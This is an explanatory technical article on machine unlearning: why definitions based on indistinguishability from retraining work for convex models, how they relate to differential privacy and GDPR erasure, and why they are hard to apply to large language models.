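# Unlearning defined as indistinguishability from retraining, and why the definition breaks down for large language models

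## Background: training with and without some of the data

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. A company might need it when a person asks for her records to be deleted, or when an engineer discovers that part of a dataset was corrupt. Deleting the data and training a new model from scratch on the rest is guaranteed to work, so researchers defined unlearning by comparison with that new model. A method succeeds if the model it produces is statistically indistinguishable from one trained without the deleted data. Researchers developed this definition while working with small, mathematically simple models. They disagree about whether it still makes sense for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and much of the disagreement concerns how training works.

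### What training does with an example

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A loss measures how badly the model does on an example. Training means adjusting the parameters until the total loss over a collection of examples, the training set D, is small.

A simple model has one parameter, θ, which is its prediction of the next number, and three training examples, 2, 4 and 9. The loss on each example is the squared distance between the prediction and the example. The total loss, (θ − 2)² + (θ − 4)² + (θ − 9)², is lowest at the average, θ = 5. If the owner of the 9 wants it removed, and we have stored the sum (15) and the count (3), we can subtract 9 from the sum and 1 from the count, then divide. This gives θ = 3, exactly what training on only 2 and 4 would have given.

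Large models offer no such shortcut because no formula gives their best parameters directly. Training instead starts from arbitrary parameters and takes many small steps, each of which moves them in the direction that lowers the loss on one example or a small batch. The toy model can be trained this way too, with θ starting at 0 and each step moving it halfway towards the current example. With the examples in the order 2, 4, 9, θ goes to 1, then 2.5, then 5.75. The step on the 4 moved θ by 1.5, so subtracting that step to remove the 4 leaves 4.25. But training without the 4 takes θ to 1 and then to 5. The subtraction fails because the 4 also changed the value of θ from which the step on the 9 started.

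Here anyone can work out the right correction by hand. In a network with billions of parameters, each training step depends in a complicated way on all the earlier ones, so a single example affects every step that follows it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), a paper by computer scientists and lawyers, concludes that there is no clean way to find one training example in a model's parameters and delete it like a row in a database. But anyone who can find the example in the training set can delete it that way before training begins.

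The literature on unlearning constantly uses three terms that follow from this. The forget set, F, is the exact list of training examples whose influence is to be removed. The retain set, D\F, is the rest of the training set. The retrained model is the result of running the original training procedure from scratch on only the retain set. Many papers call retraining the "gold standard", and Bogen and colleagues deliberately keep the quotation marks because retraining removes the listed examples but not what a model can infer about the same subject from the remaining ones. Retraining is also very expensive for the largest models, which is why people look for alternatives.

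### Why "the" retrained model is a distribution

Training involves chance because a random number generator usually sets both the parameters' starting values and the order of the examples. Order alone can matter a good deal. In the toy model, the sequence 9, 4, 2 ends at 3.125 instead of 5.75, even though the three examples and the rule are the same. Large networks have many different parameter settings with low loss, and two runs on identical data will generally finish at different ones.

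*An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats the trained model's output on any given input as a random variable. If A is the training procedure, A(D\F) denotes a probability distribution over models, and each training run draws one model from it. A difference in parameters between an unlearned model and a retrained one proves little, since two retrained models would also differ. The unlearned model needs to be indistinguishable from another draw from this distribution.

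Answering that by experiment requires many models. The organisers of a 2023 competition at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, trained 512 models on the retain set of a face image dataset and kept those models secret. Entrants wrote an algorithm that turned a model trained on all the data into 512 unlearned models, each from a different random seed, and the organisers scored how closely the two groups matched. This was feasible because every model in the contest was a small image network, a point Liu (2024) makes in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*.

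### How a language model differs

A large language model works on tokens, fragments of text that are mostly shorter than a word. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), by Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), shows a typical tokenizer cutting the name "Mia Müller" into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands, a probability of coming next. After "Mü", it may give "ller" a higher probability than "he", which would complete "Mühe", the German word for effort. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again.

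The model's real output is thus a probability distribution over whole texts. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of this quantity, commonly averaged over the tokens. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the total, and one that it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. Low loss on a passage means that the model gave its tokens high probability on average.

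Both the training run and each answer from the finished language model are random draws. Two answers to the same question can differ because they come from different models, or only because sampling produced different tokens, and a comparison of language models has to separate these two causes.

Developers also train such models in stages, each starting from the parameters produced by the previous one. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Instruction tuning continues the training on requests paired with good answers, so that the model answers a question instead of continuing it. Preference tuning then uses judgements about which of several answers is best, and safety tuning teaches the model, among other things, what to refuse. Developers often call all the stages after pretraining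 "post-training".

The stage at which a person's data entered training matters both to regulators and for unlearning. A web page about her probably entered during pretraining, and her conversations with a chatbot, if the company used them, during post-training. In July 2026 the Italian data protection authority faulted the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI partly because its privacy policy did not distinguish between the two stages, according to Mondaq's *When AI Meets Children*. Liu considers data from the later stages much easier to unlearn than pretraining data. One reason is that to retrain without a pretraining document, a developer must repeat pretraining and every later stage.

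### Membership inference

One example's influence on a model is often detectable, even though it is diffuse. Membership inference means guessing from a model whether a particular example was in its training set. The simplest version uses the model's loss on that example. Training lowers the loss on training examples, so an unusually low loss on a passage is some evidence that the passage was in the training set.

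A low loss is only a hint that a passage was in the training data, because some passages, such as stock legal phrases, have a low loss in any competent model. A more careful attacker trains reference models, some with the passage and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles. Researchers score such attacks by the share of true members they flag and the share of non-members they flag by mistake. An attack that flags 60 of 100 members and 50 of 100 non-members is hardly better than random guessing. An attack that flags only 10 of the members and no non-members finds fewer members, but it shows with some confidence that those 10 people's data was used in training.

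Membership inference is weaker than extraction, in which an attacker gets the model to reproduce the training text itself, a distinction HmbBfDI stresses. But it is a natural way to check unlearning, by running the attack on the forget set and seeing whether it still identifies the passages as training data. The result should be compared with that of the retrained model, which may have low loss on a deleted passage because the retain set contains a paraphrase or because the passage was predictable anyway. A loss far higher than the retrained model's is also a failure, because it reveals that the passage once received special treatment.

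### Where the idea came from

The first exact removal procedures were developed for reasons other than privacy. *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning* (Cauwenberghs and Poggio, 2000) describes a way to add training examples one at a time to a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of examples by a boundary with as wide a margin as possible. Each example has a coefficient that measures its influence on the boundary, and the coefficient is zero for examples on the correct side and outside the margin. The procedure can also run in reverse to remove an example. It shrinks that example's coefficient to zero while adjusting the others so that the conditions for an optimal boundary continue to hold, and it keeps track of which examples reach or leave the margin. The result is exactly the solution for the remaining examples.

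Cauwenberghs and Poggio called this decremental "unlearning". They wanted to use it to estimate a classifier's error by leaving out each example in turn and counting how many the classifier then got wrong. Done naively, this requires a separate training run for each example.

The phrase "machine unlearning" and the broader goal behind it date from 2015, when Cao and Yang's *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* proposed that systems should be able to forget a piece of data along with its "lineage", meaning everything computed from it. Two motives were privacy and security. If an attacker slips false examples into a malware detector's training set, they keep doing damage until the detector forgets them. Cao and Yang also wanted to spare users everyday annoyances. A member of their laboratory lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the lab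 member's phone kept sending him news about the show even after he had deleted the search.

Their method is the sum-and-count trick on a larger scale. They rewrote learning algorithms to use the data only through a small number of sums, stored these sums alongside the model, and subtracted the unwanted example's share when a deletion request came. For Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, retraining on a real dataset took more than a day and unlearning took less than a second. The method helps little with step-by-step training of a neural network, because each step needs a new sum, computed at parameters that depend on all the earlier sums. Subtracting an example's share from the first sum therefore makes all the later ones out of date.

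### The legal motive, and the argument over it

Cao and Yang could already point to a legal reason for forgetting. In 2014 the European Union's highest court recognised a "right to be forgotten", and by that October Google had removed 171,183 links from its search results. The right entered legislation in 2016 as Article 17 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation*, or GDPR. Article 17 entitles people to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay" on any of several grounds, for example that they have withdrawn their consent and no other legal basis applies, or that the organisation processed the data unlawfully. The article makes exceptions, including for freedom of expression and some scientific research, but does not mention trained models.

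Machine learning papers commonly assume that the right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR covers trained models. Bogen and colleagues consider this still very much open to debate, and think that deleting a whole model at one person's request would probably stretch the article too far. Regulators have not agreed on the question either. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) took the view that language models store no personal data at all. It argued that tokens are only fragments and that the parameters hold general patterns instead of facts about a particular person, so an erasure request can concern a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not the model inside it.

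That December the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, reached a different conclusion in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It reasoned that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even though the model contains no separate records. Regulators must therefore judge case by case whether a model is anonymous, and the risks the Board had in mind include membership inference. Where training was unlawful, regulators may order a company to erase part of the dataset or, if that is not possible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and argues that the right to erasure extends to the information embedded in the model.

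The Board's opinion has the wider reach, since it addresses every regulator in the European Economic Area, but it left the practical question open. Germany's federal commissioner, the BfDI, was still asking developers what they do when someone requests erasure from a model in its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models*, which ran until August 2025. A pending reform of the GDPR does not look likely to settle the argument by redefining personal data. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the member states' position of 21 October 2026 keeps the current definition, though this is a negotiating position and not yet law.

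Even on the Board's reading, the legal test differs from the one that came from computer science, which requires an unlearned model to match a retrained one. The Board counts a model as anonymous if the chance of getting anyone's personal data out of it, by means reasonably likely to be used, is insignificant. A model could pass that test while the data still shaped its parameters, and a retrained model could fail it because of other people's data in the retain set.

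## What exact and approximate unlearning require

### Exact unlearning

Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) gave the first definition of unlearning that works for randomized training procedures, in *Making AI Forget You*. One of them had received an email from the UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical data on half a million people, saying that some participants had withdrawn. By then, researchers had trained thousands of classifiers on those data.

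Write U for the unlearning procedure, which receives the trained model, D and F. With A again standing for the training procedure, exact unlearning requires, for every D and F, that

U(A(D), D, F) =_d A(D\F)

where "=_d" means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. Ginart and colleagues stated this for a single deleted record, and later papers let F be any set.

When the toy model from the background trains step by step without the 9, it ends at 2.5 if 2 comes before 4, and at 2 if 4 comes first. If the order is random, retraining gives each result half the time, and an exact procedure must do the same. A procedure that always returns 2.5 is not exact, even though retraining could have produced 2.5. Exactness is a property of the procedure, so nobody can establish it by inspecting one model.

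Retraining satisfies the definition for any learning algorithm A, even if A does nothing to protect people's data. Ginart and colleagues conclude that deletion is hard only because computation is limited, whereas privacy would be hard even with unlimited computation. They point out that even a "model" that prints its whole training set supports exact deletion, because it can print the set again without the deleted record.

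### Approximate unlearning

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, allowed the two distributions to differ slightly. For every set T of possible models, they require both

P(U(A(D), D, F) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D\F) ∈ T) + δ

P(A(D\F) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(U(A(D), D, F) ∈ T) + δ

T can be any property of a model, such as "the third parameter is positive" or "the model completes this sentence with this phone number". If δ is zero, the probabilities of any property after unlearning and after retraining must be within a factor of e^ε of each other. That factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and 22,000 at ε = 10. Setting both ε and δ to zero gives exact unlearning again.

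The toy model shows why the definition needs both inequalities. A procedure that always returns 2.5 produces that value twice as often as retraining does, which the upper inequality permits once ε reaches ln 2, about 0.69. But retraining returns 2 half the time and this procedure never does, so anyone who sees a 2 knows it came from retraining, and the lower inequality fails for every ε unless δ is at least 0.5.

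Guo and colleagues describe δ as the maximum probability that the e^ε bound fails, and when it fails, the data may not be removed at all. Suppose a company retrains the model for 99,999 of every 100,000 deletion requests and returns the original model for the other one. This procedure satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.00001. With δ = 0.01, the company could ignore one request in a hundred, so δ has to be tiny.

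Unlearning is certified when someone has proved values of ε and δ for it. Guo and colleagues require the proof to cover every dataset and every deleted record. In *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, the report on the NeurIPS competition, Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) use a weaker version that fixes one dataset and one forget set, because a contest can measure only that case. They add that for most approximate methods, the values of ε and δ are not known from theory.

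### What ε allows a test to find

A distinguisher receives one model and must decide whether it came from unlearning or from retraining. Let T be the set of models that it flags as unlearned. Guo's upper inequality then becomes a limit on the test:

share of unlearned models caught ≤ e^ε × (share of retrained models wrongly flagged) + δ

At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, a distinguisher that wrongly flags 5% of retrained models catches at most 2.718 × 0.05 + 0.00001, or about 13.6%, of unlearned ones. Flagging at random would catch 5%. Applying the lower inequality to the models that the distinguisher does not flag gives another ceiling:

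share caught ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − δ − share wrongly flagged)

Whichever ceiling is lower applies. The table works them out for δ = 0.00001.

| ε | Most it can catch if it wrongly flags 5% | Most it can catch if it wrongly flags 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 5.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 13.6% | 0.27% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 99.4% | 14.8% |
| 10 | 99.996% | 99.995% |

These limits hold for any test, however much computing power it uses. At ε = 10 they rule out almost nothing, though a good attack may not exist. At ε = 3 the guarantee gives almost no protection against a distinguisher with a 5% false alarm rate but is still quite strong against one with a 0.1% rate.

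Even ε = 1 is a weaker guarantee than it appears from the 13.6% figure. A distinguisher that flags 27% of retrained models could flag 73% of unlearned ones. That is the widest gap possible at ε = 1 under the bound in *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (2024), which treats unlearning as a game against an adversary.

The same inequalities give a lower bound on ε when a test succeeds. If a distinguisher correctly identifies half of the unlearned models while wrongly flagging 5% of the retrained ones, ε is at least the natural logarithm of 0.5/0.05, about 2.3. An unsuccessful test is much weaker evidence that ε is small, because a better test might succeed.

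Some papers replace the pair (ε, δ) with a different measure of closeness. In *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025) specify the whole curve of catches against false alarms. They use the curve that describes how hard it is to distinguish two bell curves of equal width with slightly different centres, which suits methods that mask their errors with Gaussian noise. The choice of measure affects what one can prove. In a setting with about as many parameters as examples, they needed one correction step, while an earlier analysis with an ε-based definition needed at least two.

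Other papers bound the Rényi divergence, a measure of the distance between distributions that has an adjustable order α. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) states that a Rényi bound of ε implies the usual definition with ε + log(1/δ)/(α − 1) in place of ε. At order 10 and δ = 0.00001, a Rényi bound of 1 guarantees an ε of about 2.3 under the usual definition, so ε values from papers that use different definitions are not directly comparable.

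### Why nearby parameters are not enough

Guo and colleagues give a small regression problem in which unlearning fails even though the parameters are close to those of a retrained model, so closeness in parameters is too simple a criterion for success.

A linear regression predicts a weighted sum of its inputs, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃. The training set has three examples: input (1, 0, 0) with target 1, input (0, 1, 0) with target 2, and input (0, 0, 1) with target 3. (Guo and colleagues allow any number of examples that follow this pattern.) The prediction for the last input is w₃, and the other predictions don't depend on w₃, so only the last example can change it. All weights start at zero. Training moves w₃ close to 3 if the last example is included and leaves it at exactly 0 otherwise.

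Suppose an unlearning method shrinks w₃ from 3 to 0.003. The model is very close to the retrained one, and so are its predictions. But every retrained model has w₃ = 0, so a non-zero value reveals that the model was once trained on the example. An attacker who knows that the method divides by 1,000 can even recover the target. Under the definition, "w₃ is not zero" has probability 1 after unlearning and 0 after retraining, so 1 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ holds only if δ is 1, whatever the value of ε.

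Noise can repair this. If both the unlearned and the retrained w₃ receive random noise much larger than 0.003, the two clouds of values overlap and a single value reveals little. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, take the required amount from differential privacy. If the unlearned parameters are provably within distance Δ of the retrained ones, Gaussian noise achieves (ε, δ) when its standard deviation is at least

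σ = (Δ/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

For a distance bound of Δ = 0.003, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.029, roughly ten times Δ. A smaller bound means less noise and a more accurate model, but the bound has to be proven. The Newton-step methods for convex models include such a proof.

### Which model serves as the reference

Under Guo's definition, the retrained model must be noisy too. Without noise, A(D\F) in the regression is a single point, and a noisy unlearned model has zero probability of matching it exactly. The developer must therefore add noise during the original training, which makes the model slightly worse even if nobody ever requests a deletion.

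Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, changed the comparison to avoid this cost. Their reference is a model trained on the retain set and then passed through the unlearning procedure with an empty forget set. Write s(D) for a summary of the data that the developer stores, such as an average. They require

P(U(F, A(D), s(D)) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(U(∅, A(D\F), s(D\F)) ∈ T) + δ

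and the same with the two sides exchanged, for forget sets up to some maximum size. Training no longer has to involve chance, because the unlearning procedure can add the noise on both sides of the comparison.

Sekhari and colleagues' definition is less closely tied to retraining than Guo's. A procedure that discards the model and sets every parameter to zero satisfies it with ε = 0, because both models being compared are all zeros. That procedure would normally fail Guo's version, since retraining does not produce zeros. Sekhari and colleagues therefore impose accuracy separately, through what they call deletion capacity, the largest number of records that the procedure can delete while the expected loss on new data stays within 0.01 of the best achievable. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, call a procedure "lazy" if it leaves the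 model unchanged when there is nothing to delete. For lazy procedures, the comparison is again with the ordinary retrained model.

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) loosens the reference further. It defines unlearning as certified if the output is indistinguishable from that of some procedure, not necessarily the one that trained the model, that receives only the retain set. This still limits what the output can reveal about the forget set, but the all-zero model also passes, so certification gives little information about whether the model resembles a retrained one.

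Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, use a different reference model, one retrained on corrected data. For instance, random digits replace a credit card number and the rest of the message stays. They correct the data because a celebrity's leaked address may appear in thousands of posts, and deleting all of them would damage the model needlessly.

### What the unlearning procedure can see and keep

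Guo's definition gives U the whole training set, while Sekhari's gives it only the stored summary. Storing less data lowers the risk of a breach, but it can make correct unlearning impossible. Suppose a model stores only the average of its training data, and that average is 5. The data could have been 2, 4 and 9, or 1 and 9. If the owner of the 9 asks for deletion, the correct new average is 3 in the first case and 1 in the second. The trained model and the forget set are the same in both cases, so no procedure that uses only those two things can always be right. Storing the number of examples as well would solve the problem.

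Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) build a general result on this kind of ambiguity in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*. They study forget-only unlearning, which uses the trained model and the forget set but no retained data or training records. They derive limits on how closely it can match retraining for several standard learning methods, and show that a model that can handle arbitrary deletion requests this way must memorise a certain amount about its training data. Ordinary training may discard information that is later needed for deletion.

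The protection unlearning gives also depends on what the developer keeps afterwards. *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel et al., 2020) lets the developer keep a secret internal state and requires only the published model to be indistinguishable from a retrained one. In the regression, the company could hold w₃ = 0.003 on its server and publish a noisy copy. That protects the deleted example from customers but not from someone who breaks into the server. The paper's stricter version, "perfect" unlearning, extends the requirement to the full internal state, as Mercuri and colleagues explain.

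### The relation to differential privacy

The inequalities come from differential privacy, a property of the training procedure alone. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set T of models,

P(A(D) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ T) + δ

Let D′ be D without the record to be deleted. The inequality then compares the original model with the retrained one. Swapping D and D′ gives the reverse inequality, and together they are Guo's definition with a U that does nothing. Differentially private training therefore satisfies the definition without an unlearning step, as Guo et al. and Zhang et al. both note. This holds whatever the shape of the loss, so it applies to neural networks, including language models trained with differential privacy.

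A model that allows exact unlearning need not be private. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and gives a new input the label of the closest one. Deleting an example leaves exactly the classifier that would have existed without it, so unlearning is exact and takes almost no computation. But the classifier stores everyone's data in plain form, so it is far from private.

Differential privacy requires more than unlearning because the training procedure has to hide the influence of every record before anyone asks for one to be removed. An unlearning procedure is given the records to remove. Guo and colleagues therefore put retraining, which takes extra computation, at one end of a scale and differential privacy, which usually reduces accuracy, at the other.

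Sekhari and colleagues quantified part of this difference for convex losses, which have no local minimum other than the global one. With n training examples and d parameters, unlearning by privacy alone can delete on the order of n/√d records before the loss on new data rises. Their own procedure, which uses the forget set and a stored summary, can delete on the order of n/d^(1/4). For a million examples and 10,000 parameters, ignoring constants and logarithms, privacy alone can delete 10,000 records and their procedure 100,000. Huang and Canonne later proved that no procedure that stores nothing beyond the model can improve on the privacy figure's dependence on n and d.

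### Deleting many records

Differential privacy normally protects one record at a time, while a forget set may hold hundreds. Let D₀ be the full dataset, D₁ the same data with one record missing, and so on up to D_k with k records missing. Under pure ε-privacy, where δ is zero, each step can change the probability of any set of models by a factor of at most e^ε. After k steps the factors have multiplied to

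e^ε × e^ε × … × e^ε = e^(kε)

so the guarantee for the whole group has parameter kε. For 100 records at ε = 1 it is 100, and the permitted factor is about 10⁴³. As the table above shows, a guarantee is nearly empty long before that. To keep ε = 1 for a group of 100, training would have to be private at ε = 0.01 per record, which requires far more noise.

A positive δ also grows, because each step adds another δ and multiplies the accumulated total by e^ε. After k records the total is δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, it passes 1 at the thirteenth record, and from then on this calculation guarantees nothing. The calculation assumes the worst case, and sharper ones exist for particular kinds of noise.

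A privacy guarantee and a certified unlearning guarantee can offer very different protection even when both have ε = 1. In Sarmasarkar and colleagues' definition of unlearning, ε covers the deletion of an entire, arbitrary forget set. A person who deleted all 100 of her posts would be covered at ε = 1 under that definition, but record-level privacy at ε = 1 would give her only the weaker guarantee of ε = 100. A privacy guarantee that counted all her posts as one record would avoid this problem but require more noise in training.

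The ε values can also add up over successive deletion requests. Huang and Canonne proved that k successive deletions again give kε for a lazy procedure that stores no summary, as long as the total number of deleted records stays within the procedure's limit.

### From weights to outputs, and why not back

Everything so far concerns the model itself, meaning all its parameters, but most people see only what a model produces. Indistinguishable weights imply indistinguishable outputs, by an argument that the privacy literature calls post-processing. Let g be anything that someone computes from a model: an answer, a million answers, or an attacker's verdict. For any set S of results, let T be the set of all models for which g lands in S. Then

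P(g(unlearned) ∈ S) = P(unlearned ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained ∈ T) + δ = e^ε · P(g(retrained) ∈ S) + δ

The reverse inequality follows in the same way. If g is randomized, the argument holds for each outcome of its randomness and therefore on average. The same ε and δ apply no matter how many questions someone asks.

The guarantee applies only when g works from a single model. It does not cover someone who kept the original and can compare the model before and after deletion. *The Unseen Threat* notes a related weakness for inputs that an attacker builds from one particular model.

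Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) argue in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* that even certified indistinguishability from a retrained model guarantees nothing about behaviour, because the distance between two models' weights doesn't determine how much their outputs differ. Their simplest example is the model f(x) = a·b·x. If a is 1,000, changing b by 0.01 changes the output at x = 1 by 10, so nearby parameters can produce different outputs. Distant parameters can also produce identical outputs, since swapping the values of a and b leaves the function unchanged.

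Both observations are correct, but they concern distance between parameters, which the regression on basis vectors already ruled out as a criterion. The post-processing property contradicts the broader claim about indistinguishability. Alkhatib and colleagues also show a forgotten photo for which a model unlearned with a certified method and a retrained model gave visibly different saliency maps, which show the image regions that drive a prediction. This is weak evidence because it compares only one pair of models, and two retrained models can also differ. None of this affects their separate complaint that a retrained model may itself produce unwanted content.

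Two models can have matching outputs but different weights. Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer (2020), in *Machine Unlearning*, define "weak unlearning" as a match between output distributions only. They consider classifiers in which all the data in a class belongs to one person, as in face recognition. To remove a class, they multiply the network's last layer by a matrix chosen so that images of the deleted person get plausible wrong labels. The earlier layers, which were trained on that person's images, don't change, so the weights would still differ from those of retrained models even if the outputs matched perfectly.

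*Selective and Collaborative Influence Function for Efficient Recommendation Unlearning* (2023) warns that a weakly unlearned model can still hold the deleted data and remain open to model inversion, an attack that reconstructs training data from a model. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2023) ranks matching the retrained model's outputs as the easiest target and notes that this guarantees nothing about the parameters. How much this matters depends on access to the model. A customer who can only query it may never benefit from information left in the weights, but someone who downloads it can inspect the weights or train them further.

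### Two kinds of chance in a language model

For a language model, "matching outputs" is ambiguous because training the model and generating each answer both involve randomness. The probabilities in the definitions account only for the randomness in training and unlearning.

Many evaluations always take the most probable next token, so the model gives one fixed answer per question. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that such tests can wrongly indicate successful unlearning. If a model reveals a deleted phone number in 1% of its sampled answers, the fixed answer probably won't contain it, but someone who samples 100 answers has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once.

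Sampling more answers does not replace retraining more models, however. Suppose that half of all retrained models reveal the number in 2% of their answers and the other half never do, while every unlearned model reveals it in 1%. A single answer from a randomly chosen model has a 1% chance of containing the number in either group, so comparing single answers would show no difference. But 10,000 answers from one model would distinguish the two groups, because an unlearned model would reveal the number about 100 times and a retrained one either about 200 times or never. A tester who retrained only once might get a model that never reveals the number and conclude that retraining always removes it.

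## The case for provable unlearning: convex models

For some models with a convex loss, including linear and logistic regression, a developer can meet the (ε, δ) definition in under a second and prove it. These two methods are among the most widely used in statistics and often serve as the last layer of a larger system. The proof by Guo and colleagues is short, and most later proofs follow its pattern. It relies on convexity at four points.

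### A loss with one minimum

Logistic regression sorts inputs into two classes. It computes a weighted sum of an input's features, w·x, and converts the sum into a probability with an S-shaped curve. The loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. Guo and colleagues train by minimising

L(w; D) = Σ ℓ(w·xᵢ, yᵢ) + (λn/2) · ‖w‖²

where ℓ is the loss on one of the n examples and ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The second term, called a regulariser, penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly.

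The proof first uses convexity to show that each retain set has a single retrained model, which gives the unlearning procedure a single target. Each ℓ is convex, and the regulariser is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at no less than a fixed rate in every direction. Their sum therefore has exactly one minimiser. Training that runs all the way to the minimum reaches the same model whatever the starting values or the order of the examples.

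### The Newton step

At the minimum w* of the full loss, the gradient is zero because the pulls of all the examples and the regulariser cancel out. Without one example, they no longer do. Write Δ for that example's share of the gradient at w*, including its share of the regulariser:

Δ = λw* + ∇ℓ(w*·xₙ, yₙ)

The gradient of the loss on the retain set is then −Δ, and the retrained model lies at the point where that gradient is zero. Newton's method estimates this point by assuming that the gradient changes at a constant rate as the weights move. The rates are the entries of the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the retain-set loss at w*. The estimate is

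w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

In the toy model from the background, training on 2, 4 and 9 gave θ = 5. To remove the 9, we divide the slope of (θ − 9)² at θ = 5, which is −8, by the second derivative of (θ − 2)² + (θ − 4)², which is 4. Adding the result, −2, to θ gives 3, exactly the value we would get by retraining on 2 and 4.

Convexity also matters because the formula uses the inverse of H. The regulariser contributes a curvature of λ(n − 1) in every direction, and the convex losses cannot reduce it. H is therefore invertible, and the step is at most ‖Δ‖/(λ(n − 1)) long. If the loss were flat in some direction, the step could be very large or undefined, and if it curved downwards, the step could lead towards a maximum.

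### What the step leaves behind

The Newton step was exact in the toy model because a squared loss has the same curvature everywhere. One step therefore gives exact unlearning for any least-squares regression, with ε = 0 and no noise. The curvature of the logistic loss changes with the weights, so a small gradient remains at w⁻.

Guo and colleagues bound its size under three assumptions: every input has norm at most 1, the gradient of ℓ has norm at most C, and the second derivative of ℓ changes at a rate of at most γ. The argument has four steps.

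1. At w*, the regulariser's pull, λn·w*, balances n example gradients of length at most C. So λ‖w*‖ is at most C. The deleted example's own gradient adds at most another C, so ‖Δ‖ ≤ 2C.
2. The Newton step is therefore at most 2C/(λ(n − 1)) long.
3. Over a step of length s, the curvature of each retained example's loss changes by at most γs, and the total curvature by at most γ(n − 1)s.
4. The leftover gradient is at most this change multiplied by the length of the step, γ(n − 1)s². Substituting the longest possible step gives

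‖leftover gradient‖ ≤ 4γC² / (λ²(n − 1))

For logistic regression, C = 1 and γ = 1/4. With λ = 0.01 and about a million examples, ‖Δ‖ is at most 2 and the step is at most 0.0002 long. The total curvature changes by at most 50, so the leftover gradient is at most 50 × 0.0002 = 0.01.

The third use of convexity is to show that this small gradient means w⁻ is close to the retrained weights. The loss curves upwards at a rate of at least λ(n − 1) = 10,000, so a gradient of 0.01 puts w⁻ within 0.01/10,000, or one millionth, of those weights. Doubling the dataset divides this distance by four. On a non-convex loss, a small gradient would show only that the weights are near a flat point, which could be a different minimum from the one retraining would find.

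### Hiding the remainder

Even a distance of one millionth fails the definition, for the same reason that a weight of 0.003 failed when every retrained model had exactly 0. Guo and colleagues therefore add noise to the loss before the original training. They draw a random vector b and minimise L(w; D) + b·w. The extra term tilts the loss, which moves its minimum slightly in a random direction.

Let u be the gradient left over after the Newton step. If the developer had drawn b − u instead of b, the gradient at w⁻ would be exactly zero, so w⁻ is the model that retraining would have produced with noise b − u. This step is the proof's fourth use of convexity, which ensures that each noise vector leads to exactly one retrained model. An observer can therefore tell w⁻ from a retrained model only as well as she can tell a draw of b from a draw shifted by u, and u has length at most 0.01.

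With G as the limit on the leftover gradient, Gaussian noise is sufficient if each coordinate of b has standard deviation

σ = c · G/ε, where δ = 1.5 · e^(−c²/2)

For δ = 0.00001, c is √(2 ln 150,000), or about 4.9. With G = 0.01 and ε = 1, σ is about 0.049.

This noise does little harm. If the model has 784 weights, one for each pixel of a small image, a typical b has a length of about 0.049 × √784 ≈ 1.4 and moves the minimum by at most about 1.4/10,000 = 0.00014. Deleting a single example could move it by about as much.

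### Repeated deletions

A second deletion adds its own small leftover gradient to the first. In the worst case all of these gradients point the same way, so after T deletions the total can reach T times the limit for one. Noise with σ = 0.049 is enough for one deletion, but to cover 100 at the same ε, the developer would have to train with σ = 4.9 from the beginning.

In practice, the developer chooses σ in advance, which fixes a budget of σε/c for the total leftover gradient. Each deletion uses some of the budget, and when it runs out the developer retrains with fresh noise. The promised ε covers all the deletions made so far.

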